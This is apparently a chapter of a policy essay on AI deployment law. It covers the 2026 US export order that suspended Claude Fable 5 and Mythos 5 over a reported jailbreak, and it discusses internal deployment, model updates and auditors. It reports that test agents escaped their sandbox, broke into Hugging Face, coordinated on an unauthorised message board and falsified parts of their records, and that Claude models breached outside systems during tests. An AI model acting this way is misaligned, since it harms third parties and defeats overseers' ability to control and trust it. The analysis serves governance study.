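In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control products related to "intrusion software". They were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. Their definition covered software specially designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and then either extract data or change how a program runs. The controls applied to products that generate, deliver or communicate with such software, and to the technology for developing it.

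When BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, proposed US rules in 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Security researchers objected that the definition described their ordinary work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often has to write code that defeats a protection. Under the proposed rules, explaining that code to a foreign software company, or to a colleague of another nationality in the same office, could count as an export, and the flaw would stay open while the researcher waited for a licence. Google said it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

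BIS dropped the proposal. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to attacks, and the US controls took effect in 2022 with a broad exception for cybersecurity work. Writing a rule that covered spyware without also covering most of the people who defend against it had taken more than eight years. The exemption relies on exporters knowing why they are sharing something, and a developer that offers a model to the public usually doesn't know this.

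### Weights on the control list

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, better known for its limits on chips, put model weights on the Commerce Department's control list for the first time. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. It took marginal risk into account by exempting published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

The rule applied to sending the weights abroad. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out, it covered weights and not models as such, so foreign customers could have kept using a model hosted in the United States. Secret weights seem easier to control than encryption was, because a few companies hold them and have their own commercial reasons to guard them. But leaked weights are as hard to recall as PGP.

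BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) contrasts that position with what the same department did 13 months later.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that blocked most cybersecurity work, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of vetted defenders.

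On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report on the letter, says he gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. "Foreign person" covers most people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, so the order applied to a bank in London, a French student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

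Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and that evening it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), an unnamed source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

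### What the company and the administration said

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it understood the government to be acting on a reported "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had so far received only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. It said testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. It thought that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people was disproportionate, and that the same standard would halt new releases by every frontier developer.

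Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the government's side, as given on 13 June by David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's full hacking abilities. By his account, officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said officials then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had repaired the safeguards. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, and that Anthropic should have taken it more seriously because it is known for its concern with safety and had itself lobbied for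 Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

Sacks presented this as his belief after talking to people inside and outside government, so he may not have witnessed the exchange himself. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which gives some support to Sacks's claim of a prior request. Officials may have asked for a fix without Anthropic expecting an export order.

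The trusted partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon researchers had written the report. Other details come from unnamed sources. One told the news site Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks access from China.

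Some observers saw the order as retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon then declared it a "supply chain risk". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Sacks denied any connection. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). That ruling makes the suspicion easier to understand, but it concerned a different department and doesn't show why Lutnick acted.

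### How Commerce lifted the controls

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of over 100 approved organisations and to let its own foreign staff use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in the same letter he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained blocked. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day, after 18 days.

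In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the exact terms are still undisclosed, and that Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if it decides Anthropic has broken its promises. Lutnick set out no criteria for reimposing them and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

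Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's version of the commitments. Designated agencies will test models and safeguards before the release of any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. Anthropic will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also trained a new filter to block the technique Amazon had reported, and it succeeds in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops harmless programming requests more often than before, and sends them to an older model.

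Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. In June, Anthropic and the government were arguing about whether "jailbreak" meant a minor fault or a weapon. With such a scale, they could at least have disagreed about particular scores.

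### The argument for the order

Neither Lutnick nor Sacks set out a full argument, but the order makes sense if all of the following are true:

1. Someone who can bypass Fable 5's safeguards has, in effect, obtained Mythos's hacking abilities.
2. Letting a foreigner use a model hosted in the United States is an export.
3. The danger was serious enough to justify cutting off every foreign user.
4. The government had good reason not to explain itself.

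### Does a bypass release the capability?

A universal jailbreak would come close, because the two models differ mainly in their filters. But Anthropic deliberately set its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error. A jailbreak can therefore get some blocked requests answered without producing anything dangerous.

The best evidence on this point is a comparison Anthropic ran after the order. Anthropic reports that less capable models found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found, according to Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had also obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic says every model it tested could produce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic had an interest in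 this result, but it says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the order.

The government could argue that a narrow bypass is a warning, since Anthropic itself expects someone to find a universal one eventually, and officials may not want to wait for that. This is a reasonable argument for more testing, but it applies to every model with filters, and Commerce ordered only Anthropic's models offline. A fault in Fable 5's safeguards also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had most of the abilities in question. Suspicion of Chinese access to Mythos would explain that better, if Semafor's source was right.

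### Is hosted access an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes among the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a question, so a control on weights would affect few people besides the company's foreign employees.

A model's outputs might also fall under the export rules, which define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A detailed answer about building an intrusion tool could meet that definition. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues, however, that Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and named no controlled item that the answers would help someone make.

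The order therefore depended on treating access as an export, but BIS had long taken the opposite view, as it had with rented chips. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS found that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to pass a bill that would bring remote access under export law. Such a law would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

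The Commerce Department's best reply may be that a foreign company could use distillation to copy part of a model's capability from its answers, without seeing the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, existing rules count against this argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States is not a "deemed export". That term covers domestic transfers that the law treats as shipments to the recipient's home country. The comparison is imperfect because distillation can be cheap and automatic, while reverse engineering is slow.

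Lutnick also cited a power to control items that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the power to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. Lutnick relied on another power, to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked him in a letter whether he had followed the notice process that goes with this power (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

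Judging by the published law, this is the weakest part of the argument, but a court may never rule on it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. As in *Bernstein*, the government changed course before judges could decide whether it had the power to impose the controls.

### Was a recall proportionate?

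Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for suspending access before settling the technical dispute. If officials think foreigners can reach a dangerous capability, stopping access at once is the cautious course, because a mistaken suspension can be reversed and a successful attack on a power grid can't. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault, officials had also tried a milder measure first.

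Even so, the order was poorly matched to the danger. It cut off close allies along with adversaries, and Donald Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. It barred foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards. It also took a strong tool away from people defending American networks, while attackers could still use other models that could do the same job, according to Anthropic's tests. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball's complaint that the same administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China.

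The remedy that Commerce eventually accepted, a new filter that Anthropic trained within about two weeks, suggests that a narrower measure might have worked. The filter is not perfect, and Anthropic says only that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Officials could have set a short deadline for such a fix and suspended access only if Anthropic missed it. They may have believed they had done roughly that, so it matters a great deal whether Amodei refused, and what exactly he refused.

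### Did the government have reason to keep quiet?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. Secrecy makes sense in those cases because a public notice would warn the customer. In June there were also good reasons to withhold the technique, which others could have copied, and any intelligence about a Chinese group.

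Neither reason explains why Anthropic itself received no written details. A company can't fix a fault from a spoken description alone, and Anthropic already knew how its safeguards worked. The legal grounds and the standard for lifting the order would not have helped an attacker. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, contained no technical secrets.

Secrecy also leaves other developers unsure what the government requires. The members of Congress asked which features distinguished Anthropic's models from others with similar abilities, and what a developer would have to do to avoid the same order. The Ninth Circuit panel made a similar complaint about encryption licences in 1999. Congress has since exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review, so a company in Anthropic's position has few ways to force an explanation. Anthropic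 says it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft bill that would create such a power.

### Differences from the encryption dispute

Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP even if a court had ordered him to, because thousands of people had copies. Anthropic, by contrast, switched off two hosted models within hours. Export law is therefore much more powerful against a hosted model than it was against ordinary software. Officials may also find it easier to give an order that they can undo in a day. Export law does not have this power over open weights or over a foreign model like Kimi.

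With AI models, the government also controlled something less definite than a program. Clinton's 1996 order justified encryption controls by what the software could do, not by the information in it, but officials still had to point to a particular program, and a judge could read its source code. For four days in late June, Commerce permitted the version of Anthropic's model with fewer safeguards because approved organisations used it, and blocked the version with more because the public used it. Whether a licence was needed depended on the model's abilities, filters and customers together, and Anthropic can change the filters at any time.

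This makes *Bernstein* less useful to a developer. Bernstein wanted people to read his code, whereas nobody learns ideas by reading weights, and Anthropic was trying to keep its weights secret. The speech argument looks stronger for a model's answers, which people do read. Legion has argued that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials", which a related sanctions law protects from government controls. A court might accept that argument for an answer about contract law but reject it for working attack code.

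Many people and companies wrote encryption software, so the government had to deal with each of them, and a foreign buyer who couldn't get an American product could often find an alternative. American companies could also sell a strong version at home and a weaker one abroad. Netscape, which made an early web browser, let people download the strong version if they declared that they were US citizens or residents. Restricting access this way would be much harder for Anthropic, because many requests come from other companies' software, and Anthropic may not know who is using it.

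In June 2026, a government letter to one company cut off all its customers, including British hospitals that had already begun to use Fable 5. The customers had done nothing to attract the government's attention and had no say in when access returned. The law firm Spencer Fane now advises companies that build on frontier models to have a substitute ready and to agree in advance who bears the loss if the government withdraws a model.

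## What counts as deployment

A law that applies from release has to specify when release happens. With boxed software, this was when the company shipped the discs, after which it had very little control over the copies. Beta testers often got early versions, and web services have long introduced changes gradually, but few laws depended on exactly when a product was released. The developer of a frontier model may use it internally for months, then give access to a few partners, then to the public, and might later publish the weights. Lawyers can disagree about which of these steps is deployment, just as they disagreed in June about whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an export.

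### From closed to open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. When a system is fully closed, outsiders may not know it exists. Staged release is more of a process than a fixed level of access. In 2019, for example, OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months, while it and outside partners studied possible harms.

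For legal purposes, five forms matter most:

| Form | Who can use the model | Can the developer watch, change or withdraw it? | Legal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal use** | The developer's staff and its own AI agents | Yes, if it monitors its own systems | Disputed in the EU. In California, some duties for large developers cover internal use |
| **Selected partners** | Organisations the developer approves | Yes, if it hosts the model. Mostly not if partners receive the weights | EU: "placing on the market". California: making the model available to a third party |
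| **Hosted service (API)** | Companies whose software sends requests to the model | Yes, though it may not know who the final users are | The same |
| **Consumer product** | Anyone with an account | Yes | The same, plus the EU's rules for AI systems |
| **Open weights** | Anyone with enough hardware | No, once someone has a copy | The same as for a hosted service, with some EU exemptions |

The law mainly distinguishes between internal use and access for outsiders. The same legal trigger applies to hosted models and open weights, even though the developer's control drops most sharply between the two.

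Giving partners free access to a model can count as deployment, because the EU's definition covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity. California's SB 53 excludes access that a developer gives mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Giving METR access to test GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore not be deployment, but giving a bank access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in its own software probably would.

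### Why publication cannot be undone

Publishing a model's weights is the simplest way for a dangerous capability to spread beyond the developer's supervision. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses control over what the model refuses to do. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another group did something similar with about 100 examples. A safety test before publication therefore covers only the original model, while many people may be using altered versions that nobody has tested. Researchers have also removed a closed model's protections through the service that let customers fine-tune it, but there the developer can detect the attempt and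 close the account.

Leaking a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that the developer didn't choose it. In 2022 Stability AI launched its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and Solaiman recounts that they leaked 12 days after the launch. Giving weights only to approved people is also unreliable, since any of them can pass on the file. A spy who steals the weights and keeps them secret spreads the capability less widely than a public leak does, but may work for the government the developer most wanted to exclude.

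Distillation can spread a capability without access to the weights. Someone who wants to copy one skill might collect a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, which would cost $10,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. Split across 1,000 accounts, that is 1,000 answers per account, which could easily pass for ordinary business use. A developer who hosts the teacher model can look for suspicious patterns, but nobody can do that when people run the model on their own machines.

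A developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but can't take them back after publishing. Waiting makes sense if the harm it might prevent, multiplied by the chance that further testing would reveal the danger in time, is greater than the benefits people lose by waiting. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 followed roughly this reasoning. Waiting achieves much less once someone else has published a similar model, and open models trail the frontier by only about four months. The most important decision is therefore probably made by the first developer to publish a model with a particular dangerous skill.

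### The case for open weights

Closed weights also have serious drawbacks. A researcher who has the weights can study the model's internal workings, alter it to test an explanation, and repeat the experiment years later on the same version. With a hosted model, outsiders can mostly only query it under terms the developer sets, and the developer may replace it at any time. Even METR had to let OpenAI review and approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Open weights let people publish criticism without the developer's approval.

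Open releases also limit the power of a few companies. Solaiman, who wrote the paper at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, points out that large developers are concentrated in Western countries while people use their systems everywhere. Those companies decide what counts as acceptable output for cultures they may know little about. A hosted service lets more people use a model, but the developer still makes these decisions. By contrast, more than 1,000 researchers worked openly on BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022, and decided together what data to use.

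Customers who run their own copy of a model also gain some independence. A hospital with its own copy would not have lost it in June, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. India's cyber agency could use one to examine sensitive data without sending it abroad. Toh and Jain want the most capable weights kept closed, but accept that open weights make it easier to adapt models to neglected languages, audit them independently and start new companies.

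In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government develop the ability to monitor the risks and act if they grew. Some of the evidence has since changed, because Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Openly published models with those abilities would help many defenders who can't get into a vetting programme, but would help attackers just as directly. I find the case for openness convincing for abilities already widely available, but much less convincing for the first model that can carry out a serious attack by itself.

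Open-source software is a precedent for open-weights models, since its developers can't recall it either. When researchers found the Heartbleed flaw, nobody could withdraw the vulnerable copies, but the maintainers published a fix, and most operators of large websites installed it quickly because the flaw put them at risk. But with an open-weights model, the person who would have to install the fix may be the one it is supposed to stop. A criminal who uses a model to break into networks has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses.

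Publishing a model's weights also reveals less about it than publishing source code reveals about a program, because nobody can read weights as programmers read code. Many developers who publish weights keep the training data secret, which is why Solaiman separates "downloadable" systems from "fully open" ones. The largest models spread a little more slowly because of the hardware they need, though people can rent it.

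### Harm before release

Internal use may not be the safest arrangement, even though it prevents outsiders from misusing the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives several reasons. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read the company's private code, run programs on its servers or start training runs, which no public chatbot could do. And no outside users, journalists or competitors can notice when something goes wrong.

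The models a company uses internally can be more capable than the ones it has released. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. He also cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

Software companies have always used their own unfinished programs. This rarely concerned lawmakers because a bug in an unreleased spreadsheet program mostly hurt the company that wrote it, but in 2026 unreleased AI models harmed outsiders.

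*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of a July test of how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards. Agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR's investigators had access to more than a thousand transcripts, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information.

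OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day the company connected the alarm to the intrusion, an incident it calls a "warning shot".

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find these cases. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal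 research model, and the earliest was in April. The April intrusion therefore went unnoticed for about three months, although Anthropic had the transcript.

In testing, Anthropic's models mistakenly assumed that the real systems were part of a simulation, while some of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their assigned task and attacked it anyway. A rule that takes effect when a model is sold would not have helped in either case, because the harm came from the companies' tests rather than from a customer's use.

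Other laws may still apply. A victim could sue for negligence, arguing that the developer failed to isolate its tests properly. Criminal hacking law is harder to apply, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires someone to access a computer intentionally without authorisation. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-spreading program had disabled thousands of computers, even though he had intended only the access and not the damage. By contrast, OpenAI says no human directed its agents to enter Hugging Face.

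### What the law says about internal use

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company places on the market, but it doesn't expressly say whether internal use counts. Pistillo calls this an open question. His most persuasive argument for including internal use runs as follows:

1. The Act also covers AI systems that a company "puts into service", including for its own use in the EU.
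2. A model needs tools, an interface and permissions to be useful internally, so a developer normally builds it into a system.
3. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
4. The Act's duties for models therefore apply, even if no outsider ever uses the model.

The same recital exempts a company from the duties if it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A tool that ranks the company's job applicants would fail the second condition. A coding agent that helps build the next commercial model is harder to classify, because it may be extremely useful without being "essential".

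The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper think the scientific research exemption should not cover a system that speeds up commercial AI development. The testing exemption is a bigger obstacle to applying the Act in cases like the July incident. OpenAI was evaluating its research model, so it could argue that the model had not yet entered service. The system's location also matters, though Pistillo argues that the Act could apply to a system abroad if the developer's European staff use its output.

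California's SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer makes it available to a third party, but the law also covers internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, they must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper found nearly identical provisions in New York's RAISE Act as it stood in January 2026.

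Neither law defines "extensively". According to METR, OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, which is extensive in any ordinary sense. A company could still argue that testing a model is different from using it.

The quarterly summaries might not have revealed the problem either. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board, so a summary covering April to June could have omitted it in good faith. The state receives the company's summary but not the test data, and has no independent way to check the summary.

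California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion may not apply, but a lawyer could dispute whether the falsification meets the rest of the definition.

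The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed federal law, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an evaluation programme and would forbid them to deploy a system that did not comply. But it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

Lawmakers could apply the full set of duties to every internal use, but developers discover dangerous abilities by running experiments, and they might run fewer if each one required paperwork. A narrower rule could apply when a developer runs a highly capable model with reduced safeguards on machines with any connection to outside networks, whether or not it is a test. Drug law offers some precedent, since US companies must submit their plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they test a new drug on people, usually years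 before they can sell it.

### When a hosted model changes

A developer can change a hosted model overnight for everyone who uses it. It can retrain the weights or change the model's instructions, filters, tools or the amount of computation used for each answer. A legal test based only on the weights would miss most of these changes, even though, as Ansari points out, tools and a lasting memory can turn a fairly modest model into a powerful agent.

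The European Commission treats a developer's further training of its model as a later stage of the same model, so an update is not a new placing on the market, but the developer's duties continue. Developers who have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice must update their report on a model that poses systemic risk when its capabilities change materially. The code's examples of such changes include access to more tools and more computation at inference. California requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, and large developers must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Both approaches leave developers much of the decision about whether a change requires reporting.

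Small changes can add up without any one of them seeming material. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time, and each weekly update raises that rate by a twentieth of its current value. After $n$ updates, the rate is

$$10\% \times 1.05^n$$

It passes 20% after 15 weeks, although the largest single increase was about one percentage point. Kwon and Casper describe the same problem for internal models that developers adjust daily. Part of the solution would be to compare each update with the last version that testers fully assessed instead of with last week's version.

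Requiring approval for every update would be a mistake, because some updates repair safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in about two weeks, and a long review would have left a known bypass open for longer. US medical device law offers a possible compromise. Manufacturers generally need a new review for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but makers of AI-enabled devices can get advance approval for a plan that specifies future changes and the tests each must pass. Under a similar plan, a model developer could tighten filters immediately and report the change afterwards, but new tools or large increases in capability would require new tests first.

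In the EU, whether an update counts as a new release can also determine which liability law applies. A recital of the new Product Liability Directive says that a product substantially modified by a software update should count as placed on the market when the modification happens. A substantial update in 2027 could therefore bring an older model under the new rules. This will give developers a reason to call their updates minor and people harmed by the model a reason to call them substantial.

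## Who should set deployment rules

Somebody has to decide whether an update to a model is substantial, whether the safeguards are good enough and whether to release the model at all. With ordinary software, the vendor decided. Microsoft chose when a new version of Excel was ready, and customers who disagreed could keep the old one. This was tolerable because a bad release mainly hurt the people who had bought the program, and they could complain or switch. A frontier model can harm people who have never used it, so they have some claim to a say in these decisions, usually through a government.

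A good rule-maker would know the model well, including which tests nobody has run. It would gain nothing from a release and lose nothing from a delay. It would answer to the people who bear the risk. It would decide within weeks, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four months. Its decisions would apply wherever people use the model, and it could make companies obey them. No candidate does well on all six counts, as this rough scoring suggests:

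| | Knowledge of the model | Freedom from conflict | Democratic authority | Speed | Reach | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | High | Very low | None | Hours | Worldwide | Complete, for a model it hosts |
| **Auditor** | Depends on access | Low if the developer pays | None | Weeks | Wherever its contract applies | None of its own |
| **US state** | Low | Fairly high | High | Years to pass a law | One state, often more in practice | Mostly fines |
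| **Federal government** | Medium | Mixed, since it is also a customer | High | Hours by order, years by statute | National, and wider through export law | Strong |
| **European Union** | Low to medium | Fairly high | Medium | Months | The EU market | Large fines and withdrawal |
| **International body** | Low | Depends on its members | Low | Years | Potentially worldwide | Depends on its members |

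### Developers

Developers know the most about their models and can act fastest. They have the transcripts of their tests, can run another test the same afternoon, and can delay a release without proving anything to a court. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, although no American law required it to.

A developer bears only part of the harm it might cause. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion and give its customers another $3 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the total benefit, so the company should not go ahead. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, half of what it would earn. A board that considered only the company's finances would approve the release. The people who run these companies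 do care about other things, but deployment rules shouldn't depend on that.

Developers can also rewrite the policies that restrain them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, finds that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years. Anthropic, for example, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that describes the safeguards it thinks it needs as its models become more capable. In version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate.

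A company can reasonably argue against pausing alone, because its customers and researchers may move to a less careful rival, leaving the world no safer. This is a good reason to adopt a rule that binds rivals too, rather than rely on one company's promise.

All three companies have published blueprints for federal legislation, which suggests that they accept this at least in part. Khan (2026) goes through OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI published the blueprint on 2 June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A developer can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that it already complies with and that new competitors would find expensive.

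### Independent auditors

An outside auditor with good access could have much of a developer's knowledge and less of its bias. But "audit" can refer to two different jobs. A compliance auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety policy, so a company with a weak policy can pass easily. A verifier checks whether the model is safe enough to use. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* calls verification an "independent crash test". It proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, work with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts to decide how much risk is acceptable.

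Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which creates an obvious problem. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. A developer might also shop around. If each auditor has a 70% chance of rejecting an unsafe model, and a developer can quietly try three and publish the best opinion, the chance that at least one approves is

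$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

This assumes that the auditors make their mistakes independently. If they all use the same tests, the developer gains less from shopping around for an auditor, but a second opinion is also less useful to everyone else.

Legislators know how to reduce these conflicts. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. A regulator could also assign auditors so that developers don't choose their own. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said his colleagues were considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to deal with companies that select and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption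 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Deciding what the auditor should measure is harder. At the same panel Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said lawmakers must settle that first and suggested using established standards bodies. An AI auditor has nothing as firm to check against as the bank statement a financial auditor uses to verify a company's stated cash. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended on how it counted cheating. Standards bodies could at least make auditors report such choices in the same way. But they often take years to agree on a standard, and by then developers might have moved on to a different kind of model.

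Outside evaluation is still mostly voluntary. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which should give them a much better view than a few weeks of access before a release. The pledges' value depends on whether evaluators can publish their findings without the company's approval. Illinois has gone further than other states with SB 315, which provides for audits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would instead have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, giving those developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would encourage developers to volunteer for certification, but a careless certifier could leave injured people with a weaker claim.

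### US states

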